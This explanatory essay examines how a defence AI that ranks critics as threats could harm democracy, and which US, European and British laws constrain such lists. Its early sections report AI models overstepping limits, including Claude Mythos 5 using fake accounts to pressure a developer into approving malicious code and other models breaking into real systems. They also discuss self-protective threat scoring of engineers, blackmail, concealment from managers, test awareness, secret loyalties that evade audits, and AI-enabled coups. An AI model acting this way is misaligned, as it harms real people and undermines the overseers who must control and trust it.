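The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked another model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the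 model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The model therefore targeted someone whose approval it needed, but this developer had no control over the model itself.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Most of these transcripts did not come from cybersecurity tests, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model would break in given the chance.

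After the first reports of these incidents and the one at AISI, Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models' behaviour, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls "motivated reasoning" and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault is close to what the obstacle argument predicts.

None of these experiments or incidents tested whether an AI system would rank its overseers as threats. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, lists behaviours including blackmail, sabotage, leaking information, lying and interfering with oversight, but not this one. Giving an engineer an unfairly high threat score would be similar to some of these behaviours, but there is no direct evidence that a model has done it.

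### Reasons for doubt

The blackmail test gave Claude a deadline, a secret and an email account, a combination that few real systems will encounter. Pistillo and colleagues take the risk seriously, but they accept that a model that behaves badly in a laboratory may not do so in deployment.

Experiments can also make a model's behaviour look more deliberate than it is. Martin and Mercer discuss one in which a language model traded shares on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. They argue that the model was simply pursuing its stated goal of making money, and that management's disapproval, which would have deterred most people, had no bearing on that goal. They may be right, but a model that ignores an obvious limit could still put the engineer on a list, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

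The tests could also make models look safer than they are. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. Graves describes a technique that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. Its results suggested that two Claude models had suspected a test more often than they said so in their answers.

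The strongest reason for doubt is that a system could produce the same list by following a bad definition. With a loose definition of hostility, the ministry's scoring formula ranked the engineer above a foreign agent without having any goal of its own, and Turkey's navy flagged thousands of officers with a spreadsheet. If a defence AI produced a list of critics tomorrow, a vague definition would be a much more likely cause than misalignment, although somebody could also have built in a secret loyalty.

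The two explanations can be hard to separate, because a system that reads "protect the military's ability to act" as including itself may only be taking its instructions too literally. Testers could give it files on two engineers that are identical except that one engineer can switch off this system and the other can switch off a different, equally important one. If the system is only applying the ministry's definition, it should give both engineers the same score. If it consistently scores the first engineer higher, the testers would have good reason to suspect that it is protecting itself. Equal scores would be less informative, because the system might have recognised the test.

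Current models may also lack the ability to do much harm in secret. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto the review.

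This judgement is less reassuring about a threat list than about a catastrophe. A model would probably need to do many difficult things unnoticed to cause a catastrophe, but it could raise a few people's scores as part of its normal work. The judgement will also become less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic names sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its assessment.

### Treating the AI system as a possible insider threat

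Governments already run insider-threat programmes for people, and some researchers want to extend them to AI. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model with access to secrets can leak, steal or sabotage, just as an employee can. The usual American definition of an insider threat includes unintended harm, so an agency could apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

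Many AI systems already have this kind of access. The Pentagon has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. But most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model under the conditions in which it will be used and monitoring it for as long as it is in use. They also want controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring. Agencies would decide in advance what behaviour should lead them to revoke a model's access, as they do for employees with security clearances.

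Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, is more concerned about models that distort what officials believe. She compares such models to Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union while running the section that was supposed to catch Soviet spies. Philby stole secrets and also influenced how Britain and the United States understood the Soviet threat. An AI system that selects and ranks reports has a similar influence, even if it has no motive to mislead anyone.

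She suggests that agencies appoint AI counterintelligence officers, who would check which data each system had used and which reports it had shaped. They would also re-examine the systems regularly, because a model that was safe when the agency bought it may not stay safe. If a system proved unreliable, the agency would have to repair the software and reopen the judgements it had influenced. With a threat list, that would mean reviewing every name the system had added and finding out what officials had done to those people.

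The methods agencies use on people are not a very encouraging precedent. Martin and Mercer say many have little evidence behind them. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets, and Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades, partly while working in FBI counterintelligence. AI systems are easier to examine in some ways, because an agency can copy a model, run it thousands of times on slightly different files and inspect some of its internal activity.

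An agency that took this approach would also have to be careful about what a system reported about its own overseers, such as a high score for an engineer who can switch it off. If an employee accused the auditor who was checking his accounts, the accusation might be true, but a sensible investigator would look for other evidence before suspending the auditor.

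## What harm would such a list do to a democracy?

Even if a ministry follows this advice and suspends nobody because of a score, its list could still do harm. People who think they might be on it may become more careful about what they say and whom they meet.

### Chilling effects

Researchers call this a chilling effect. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong, defines it as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of repercussions, and notes that there is little large-scale research on it. Silence is hard to measure because it leaves no record, so several well-known studies compare what people did online before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much the NSA was collecting.

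Jon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after the Snowden leaks in a 2016 article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. He used a Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords to choose 48 articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and counted their views over 32 months. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. He also fitted separate trend lines to the two periods. The gap between them indicated an immediate drop of about a third, or a quarter if he left out the article on Hamas, whose traffic soared during two conflicts in Gaza.

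Whether the effect lasted also depends on whether the Hamas article is included. With it, views kept rising after the drop at much the same rate as before, but without it, a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that Penney had data only for desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a gradual decline but not a sudden drop in one month, so the evidence for a short-term effect is much better than for a lasting one.

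An earlier study of Google searches found a far smaller change, a fall of about 5% in searches for sensitive terms, according to The Signpost. Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports that the study covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners, and that one of the researchers, Catherine Tucker, was sceptical at first.

Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University tested how surveillance affects speech, rather than reading about terrorism. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, reminded about half of them of the NSA's surveillance, and asked whether they would be willing to give their opinion (Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*). People who thought most Americans disagreed with them were less likely to comment, as Reason (2016) reported.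 People who thought they were in the majority were also inhibited by the surveillance if they believed it was necessary. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

In a field experiment on a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues also found that surveillance caused self-censorship, but they describe the effect as subtle and found no difference between social groups. In *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017), Penney had reported stronger effects among women and younger people. If he is right, a threat list would probably silence junior researchers before senior ones.

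None of these studies involved a military threat list. They mostly measured how people reacted to surveillance of everybody, and a person who suspects an agency has singled them out might react more strongly. For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney surveyed people about several hypothetical scenarios. Government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally had the greatest effect.

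The list would have a chilling effect only once people knew or suspected that it existed, either because it leaked or because a critic lost a security clearance and colleagues guessed why. Secrecy would then make the effect worse, because people who were not on the list could not find that out.

### Lawmakers, academics and engineers

Civilian control of the military means elected politicians decide what the armed forces may do, and officers answer to them. A threat list would partly reverse this, because officers would be assessing the politicians who oversee them. A senator who knew the military was scoring lawmakers might decide not to ask about a failed weapons programme. If she asked anyway, officers who had seen her score might give her a less complete answer.

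Even an effect as small as the one in the Google study could change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 13 of a committee's 25 members support an inquiry into the ranking system. If the list makes one of them withdraw support, the inquiry fails.

Lawmakers may also react by asking more questions, as Senator Ervin did about the US Army's files on civilians. But that took a former officer willing to talk and a senator willing to act, and a threat list could discourage both.

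A list could also leave fewer academics to test official claims. Suppose ten researchers study military AI, and each has a one in five chance of finding a particular fault within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is about 89%. If seven move to safer subjects, that chance falls to about 49%. The three who stay may also be the ones on the best terms with the ministry, since they have the least to fear from it.

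A few months after Snowden's leaks, PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 520 American writers. One in six had curbed what they wrote or said for fear of surveillance, according to The Intercept (2016). The survey relied on self-reports, and the writers most worried about surveillance may have been the most likely to reply.

Engineers are often the first to know that a system has a fault. If reporting it raises an engineer's threat score, her colleagues will learn to keep quiet or to describe faults vaguely. Complaints will then fall, and managers could easily take this as a sign that the system has improved. If the fault is in the ranking system itself, the ministry will keep using the scores that discouraged people from reporting it.

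### Why a score is hard to contest

If an agency accuses a professor of meeting a foreign spy on a particular day, she can look for a train ticket or a witness to show she was somewhere else. But if the agency gives her a threat score of 32, she has no specific claim to disprove. She may not know she has a score, and even if she does, the agency may keep its criteria secret, as the Pentagon normally does.

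Correcting a mistake may not help her much either. An officer who disproved one small entry on the Turkish navy's scorecard, such as the one about doctorates, would barely have changed his total. If a language model produced the score, it may be unclear which facts affected it. The model can write a plausible explanation, but this may not be how it arrived at the number.

A score is also a prediction, and nobody can prove that they will never do something. If the professor does nothing harmful for five years, the agency can say that monitoring deterred her. Other agencies may treat her place on the list as independent evidence against her.

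People tend to question an accuser's motives, and a jealous colleague who denounced a professor would have to answer for the accusation. They may be less likely to question an AI's threat score, because it seems impartial.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The harms described so far leave the democracy functioning. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers a worse outcome, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. It covers military coups and what it calls executive coups, in which a head of state removes the limits on his own power. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup.

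They start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to use force, civil servants have to run the government and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had made it a public scandal. If AI systems could do all these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

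Davidson and colleagues write about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In April 2025 they said such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely, and a target list would add to each.

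A government might openly build AI systems that obey a single person. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. The head of state could ask for such robots without planning a coup, simply because he wants systems that do what he says.

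A target list would identify the people for such systems to act against. If AI compiled it, the leader would also need fewer analysts and clerks, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the list. Insiders exposed both the US Army's domestic surveillance and South Korea's arrest list.

The leader might not need force. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could give everyone on the list a tax audit, a licence inspection and a security review. Each check might be lawful on its own, but the government's supporters would face none.

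An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for someone else. Unlike misalignment, a secret loyalty is deliberate. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange one. If the company's AI systems design their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and the military could eventually buy a system that has it.

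A ranking system with a secret loyalty could give its master's rivals higher threat scores and his friends lower ones. Officers who believed the list was neutral would then act against the rivals without knowing whom they were helping. The system could also list as threats the engineers most likely to discover the loyalty.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first test models built with a narrow secret loyalty to a politician. Black-box audits mostly missed the loyalty, but checks of the training data caught it. The loyalty appeared only in limited circumstances, so it is unclear whether a loyalty broad enough to shape an entire threat list would be as hard to find.

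A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anything available to their opponents. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, which could let them accumulate power unnoticed. Davidson and colleagues expect that a delay of a few months before public release will matter much more once AI speeds up AI research, which is one reason they want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems.

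A leader with exclusive access to the AI could turn a list of critics into a plan by asking whose opposition mattered most. He could also use it to predict which officials would obey him, which coup planners have always needed to know. The people on the list would have no equally capable system to help them challenge their scores or organise a defence.

### Objections and replies

Armies and police forces still consist of people, and today's AI systems cannot replace them. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and present their argument as a warning about more advanced systems. They add that a coup may not require a fully automated army, because small forces have succeeded when nobody intervened. In 1967, for example, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with only 10% of military AI systems loyal to the plotters if the other 90%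 did nothing.

He also concedes this would be technically difficult. An automated military would use hundreds of different systems, and contractors and security staff would look for flaws in them. In 2025 he thought a secret loyalty would be very hard to hide, because models behaved unpredictably, companies kept records of their training data, and somebody might invent a better test years later. Lamerton and Roger's results support his point about training data but are less encouraging about outside tests.

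A government could use selective audits and inspections against its critics much sooner, because these mostly involve reading files and writing letters, and language models can already do much of that work.

Another objection comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups depend mainly on what soldiers expect to happen. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they think will win. On this view, a plotter has to convince people that he has already won, and better weapons do not guarantee that.

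Davidson finds Singh's theory fairly convincing, but thinks it also explains how a minority can take power. He describes a tactic in which the plotter gathers the senior commanders and announces that they all support him. If nobody objects, each commander may take the others' silence for agreement. A target list would help the plotter because it identifies the people most likely to object. If they are arrested or too afraid to speak, his false claim of support becomes easier to believe.

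Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the plotter's opponents might also have powerful AI. Davidson replied that this would not help them much if the government controlled the army's robots, since outsiders could not install their own software on them. Filan also suggested that a company able to build secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI was secretly disloyal to the company. Davidson was not fully persuaded, but agreed that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to put its systems in charge of an army.

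Governments made and used target lists long before they had AI. Turkey's navy needed only a spreadsheet and willing officials. Replacing those officials with software would have saved time, but few of them seem to have resisted the work.

How much risk AI would add therefore depends on how many people would otherwise refuse. Davidson considers American soldiers very loyal to the Constitution, so replacing them would remove a strong protection. He still thinks executive coups are a greater risk in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already faces few limits and AI would have fewer left to remove.

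## What does the law forbid?

An official who wants to refuse an order is in a stronger position if a law clearly forbids it. No American statute deals specifically with threat scores, so officials told to rank the government's critics would have to rely on older, broader rules. Most of these restrict how the government gets information or what it does to a person. They are weaker against a list that officials compile from material they already have and keep to themselves.

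### The First Amendment and Laird v. Tatum

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for their opinions. It protects harsh criticism of the military, and even calls to break the law, unless the speaker is inciting immediate lawbreaking that is likely to happen. If the Pentagon cancelled a professor's grant because she had written about civilian deaths, she could sue. She would have to show that her writing was a substantial reason for the decision, and the Pentagon could still win by proving that it would have cancelled the grant anyway. A threat score makes it harder to determine what role her writing played, because her articles might have added only a few points to a total that also included foreign travel and a co-author in Beijing.

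If officials never act on the score, she may have no case under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The plaintiffs in that case said that the Army's Vietnam-era data-gathering discouraged people from speaking. The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, without deciding whether the surveillance was proper. It held that feeling discouraged was not enough, and that a plaintiff must show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

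The plaintiffs' lawyer had told the trial judge that the plaintiffs feared the Army would arrive in some future disorder with "its list of troublemakers" and start rounding people up. The judge replied that "we still sit here with the writ of habeas corpus", meaning that a court could free anyone the Army wrongly detained. But habeas corpus does not protect people from being watched if they are never detained.

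The lawyer also conceded that his clients were not frightened themselves, and said they represented millions of less courageous Americans. The Court counted this against them, because people can sue only over harm to themselves. People who sue the Army over a chilling effect will have trouble proving that it affects them, because their willingness to sue is evidence that they are not afraid.

The Court accepted that a chilling effect can matter when the government also has some direct power over the person. It cited a case in which New York dismissed or threatened teachers under loyalty rules so complicated that they had to guess which remarks might get them fired. A professor at a state university who lost her job under a vague definition of "threat" could make the same argument.

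Most of the Army's information came from the press and from meetings open to the public, and the lower court had found nothing in it that "a good newspaper reporter" could not have gathered. A language model that read only a professor's published articles and posts would also gather nothing a reporter could not. A reporter could not do this for a million people, but *Laird* gives a court little reason to treat that difference in scale as decisive.

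The scale of the Army's programme was in dispute. According to the government's filings, about 1,000 agents spent 94% of their time on other work, mainly vetting people who needed access to secrets. That would leave the equivalent of about 60 full-time agents for domestic surveillance, compared with the 1,500 that Just Security reports.

The majority thought that Congress should monitor such programmes through its committees and its control of spending. This is sensible, but it works badly if the military's list includes members of those committees. Senator Ervin evidently did not think Congress was enough, since he argued in the Supreme Court on the plaintiffs' side. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, wrote that no law had authorised the Army to watch civilians. Justice William Rehnquist had defended the Army's programme before Ervin's subcommittee as a Justice Department official, but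 he declined to step aside and cast one of the majority's five votes. Without his vote, the Court would have tied and the plaintiffs' case would have gone ahead.

The Court has since made such cases harder to bring. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged NSA surveillance. The Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the agency, which kept its targets secret, was about to intercept their communications.

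### The Privacy Act

Congress never passed Ervin's ban on Army surveillance, but in 1974 it passed the Privacy Act, which he had sponsored in the Senate. One of its provisions is the closest thing in American law to a ban on the imagined list. Federal agencies, including the Pentagon, may not keep a record describing how a citizen or permanent resident exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person has agreed to it, or it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. An agency can exempt classified files from other parts of the Act, such as the right to see and correct one's own record, but not from this provision.

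The exception for law enforcement is broad, and courts disagree about how broad. In 2004 the FBI wrote a threat assessment of Antiwar.com, a website that had posted a copy of an FBI list of terrorism suspects. The site's founders later learned of it and sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete the assessment because the bureau could not connect it to any continuing investigation. But the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that an agency can keep a record if it was pertinent when the agency collected it. An academic's chance of getting an old file deleted may therefore depend on where she sues.

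An agency might also argue that a score of 32 is only a number and does not describe anyone's speech. That argument would be weak if the file showed that her articles had raised the score, but a language model's file might not show this. Even if she won, she would be unlikely to get much money. The Act provides damages only for intentional or wilful violations, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that these damages cover financial losses but not distress. An academic who gave up a research topic out of fear would probably get nothing.

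### What soldiers may do at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, but very few prosecutions are known. Soldiers who arrested a professor on the AI's list on an ordinary criminal charge would probably break this law.

Soldiers who only compiled the list probably would not violate the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in enforcing civilian law. To decide whether the military has broken that law, several courts have asked whether it used power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", a phrase from *Laird v. Tatum*. Secretly scoring someone is none of these. Another statute lets the military give civilian police information it collects during normal operations, so it could also pass on a name and leave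 the arrest to them.

Presidents also have wide exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets them use troops against rebellion and some kinds of domestic violence. Just Security reports that Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities in 2025 to police protests. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the deployment in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, because troops had set up traffic blockades and controlled crowds. The government appealed.

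If the list led to detention, a clearer rule would apply. Under the Non-Detention Act of 1971, the government can't imprison a citizen without authority from Congress, and a threat score isn't such authority.

The Pentagon's own rules come closer to banning the list itself. In March 1971, after the CONUS Intel scandal, it adopted a restriction that became Directive 5200.27, reissued in 1980. The directive bars staff from gathering information on people outside the department solely because they lawfully oppose government policy. It also bars physical and electronic surveillance of elected officials, and requires high-level approval for computer data banks about outsiders. TALON accumulated reports on peaceful protests while this directive was in force, which suggests that a written rule is not enough to prevent such collection.

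The directive does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. They follow Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, and procedures that the attorney general approves. Under the order, they may not use foreign-intelligence collection to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The procedures, which the Pentagon rewrote in 2016, bar the agencies from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor speech and other protected activities. The order also bans assassination, so a list of critics to kill would violate it as well as the Constitution and ordinary murder laws.

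The word "solely" weakens these rules, as it weakens the FBI's rule on who can go on its watch list. An analyst needs only one other reason to examine a critic, and a foreign contact may be enough. Just Security points out that the Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. Americans with even a distant connection to them could become subjects of foreign-intelligence work. NSPM-7's focus on foreign funding could have the same effect.

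The president can change the order and the defence secretary can change the directive, and neither document gives a person on the list a right to sue.

### Speech or debate in Congress

The Constitution gives lawmakers an extra protection. Under the Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. Courts apply the clause to votes, hearings, committee reports and other legislative work.

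In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held that under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause nobody could question him or his aides about the meeting, but that the clause did not cover his arrangements with a private publisher. In 1979 the Court ruled that the clause did not protect press releases or newsletters either. The clause therefore protects a senator who attacks a weapons programme at a hearing, but if she repeats the attack on television she has to rely on the First Amendment, like anyone else.

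The Speech or Debate Clause can also restrict investigators. In 2007 an appeals court held that FBI agents searching the office of Representative William Jefferson, a bribery suspect, had violated the clause by looking through his legislative papers before he could object. If a military system secretly raised a senator's score because of her questions at a hearing, her lawyers could argue that the military was holding her to account for legislative work. But a secret score is not a prosecution, a subpoena or a search, and no court appears to have decided whether raising it would mean she was being "questioned" under the clause.

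### Location data and the purchase gap

Courts have done more to limit the information that might go into a list. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches for evidence of a crime. But for decades, courts held that people lost this protection for records they had shared with a business, such as a bank or phone company.

The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of location records from a phone company. It extended that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery until half an hour after. Google eventually gave them three names. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining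 data for even this short period was a search. It noted that brief monitoring can reveal a person's political and professional associations, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been valid.

The dissenting justices in *Chatrie* warned of "seismic" effects, according to CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026), but Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental". The narrower reading is more useful for a military watch list, because both cases concern data that the government demanded from a company.

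Agencies can often buy similar data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps. The agencies argue that *Carpenter* does not apply to purchases, because nobody forces the seller to hand over the data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not directly decided the question. In *Chatrie*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which supports the agencies' argument. But she also rejected the idea that ordinary phone use leaves companies free to pass a person's location on to the government, and that reasoning seems to apply equally to a sale.

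The gap may matter more as the older method stops working. In July 2025 Google began storing location histories on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*.

The military buys data in this market, but the Pentagon has not revealed how much. Just Security lists several purchases that journalists and lawmakers have uncovered. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) received location data that included devices in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history.

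None of this shows that the military used the data to find critics. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it kept American location data separate, and that staff had received permission to search it only five times in two and a half years. That is a meaningful restriction, but the agency imposed it on itself. The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for bought data calls for extra protection for sensitive data, but it also lets each agency decide what is sensitive and which protections to apply.

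The Pentagon's procedures under Executive Order 12333 widen the gap further, because their definition of publicly available information includes anything the public can buy.

### Bills to end warrantless purchases

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up.

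Its supporters have since tried to attach the idea to the renewal of Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. POGO, an American watchdog group, names two bipartisan bills in *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*: the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the SAFE Act. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lofgren describes the first as banning the federal government from buying Americans' data. In the House text before the U.S. Congress, however, the heading of the relevant section refers only to purchases by "Federal law enforcement". Whether the ban would cover the Pentagon, which is not mainly a law enforcement agency, would depend on the bill's definitions.

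House leaders preferred a five-year extension of Section 702 that left data purchases alone, according to POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*. In mid-2026 an attempt to extend Section 702 failed to advance in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in opposing it (Common Dreams, 2026). The Government Surveillance Reform Act was still pending in July 2026, and there is no public sign that it has passed since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

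### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

From October 2024 until June 2026, the United States had a rule that covered almost exactly this situation. In NSM-25, his memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden committed the government to using AI while "protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" (the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024)). A separate framework barred agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free expression.

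The framework also covered people whom a system listed for other reasons. Using AI to classify someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat counted as "high-impact" if the result could affect the person's liberty, job or rights. Before using AI in this way, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators.

The framework had its own weaknesses. It also used the word "solely", and senior officials could waive some of its requirements. Just Security says it gave agencies too much discretion and depended almost entirely on internal oversight. But an engineer told to build the imagined system could have pointed to a specific line that forbade it.

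Trump rescinded the memorandum and its framework on 5 June 2026. Under the replacement, NSPM-11, agencies may not use AI to "censor free speech", build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" (the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this. The other terms of NSPM-11 mostly concern faster adoption of AI and the government's control over its AI suppliers.

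NSPM-11's wording on speech is in one respect blunter than its predecessor's, and an official could cite it to oppose a list of critics. But keeping a watch list is not obviously censorship, and a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little unless another law makes the surveillance unlawful. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, an American privacy group, criticizes the memorandum for having no equivalent of the old framework. It also objects to the reference to the privacy of "American citizens", since many non-citizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

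Two former officials are less critical in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum bans unlawful domestic surveillance but leaves open who decides what the ban covers. He wants Congress to write the ban into law. A new president removed NSM-25's protections with a signature, which supports his case.

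The administration says existing law is enough. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that AI contracts needed no extra restriction, because the law and Pentagon policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. This argument is more convincing for wiretapping, which statutes regulate in detail, than for purchased data, which the Pentagon does not count as mass domestic surveillance.

More detailed rules may exist by now. Under NSPM-11, officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. As of early December there was no public sign of one, although they could have issued it without publishing it. The policy should stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require testing, human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact uses of AI, so a policy that followed them could restore part of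 what the old framework provided.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act bans several practices that resemble parts of the imagined system, including some kinds of social scoring, predicting solely from a profile that a person will commit a crime, and using biometric data to infer political opinions. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU governments kept responsibility for national security. If a defence ministry passed its ranking system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

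The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. It binds 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey, and their armed forces must respect privacy and free expression. A government may interfere with these rights to protect national security, but only if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied this to lists of political activists. John Catt, a British peace campaigner, regularly attended protests against an arms company in Brighton. Police recorded his attendance in a database on "domestic extremism", although he had no criminal record and nobody considered him violent. In 2019, the court ruled that keeping the records had violated his right to privacy. It stressed that information about political opinions needs special protection and that the police had no firm time limit for deleting it.

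The court is also more willing than the US Supreme Court to hear complaints about secret surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it held that people can challenge a surveillance law without proving that anyone spied on them, if the law could affect them and their own country offers no effective remedy. The plaintiffs in *Laird* might well have got a hearing under that rule.

The European Court of Human Rights usually takes years to rule, and it relies on governments to carry out its rulings. Turkey was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights throughout the purge of its armed forces, though it formally suspended some of its obligations during the state of emergency after the coup attempt.

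In Britain, a minister needs approval from both the prime minister and a judge to intercept a legislator's communications. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced this rule. It replaced Prime Minister Harold Wilson's 1966 promise that the government would not tap MPs' phones, which a tribunal ruled in 2015 had no legal force. A 2024 amendment lets the prime minister name up to five other ministers to approve urgent cases when the prime minister is unavailable.

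The procedure makes it harder for one minister to spy on a rival, but a prime minister could still approve spying on a critic if the judge agreed. It covers only interception and, under a similar provision, hacking, so software that scored MPs from their speeches and public posts would not need the prime minister's approval under either provision.

British law is stricter than American law about bought data, at least for the civilian intelligence agencies. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ generally need a warrant to keep and examine large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to them, even if they bought the data. Since 2024 they have had an easier procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy.

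### One senator, one professor and one engineer

Suppose that the senator, the professor and the engineer are all American citizens, and that the list belongs to the Pentagon.

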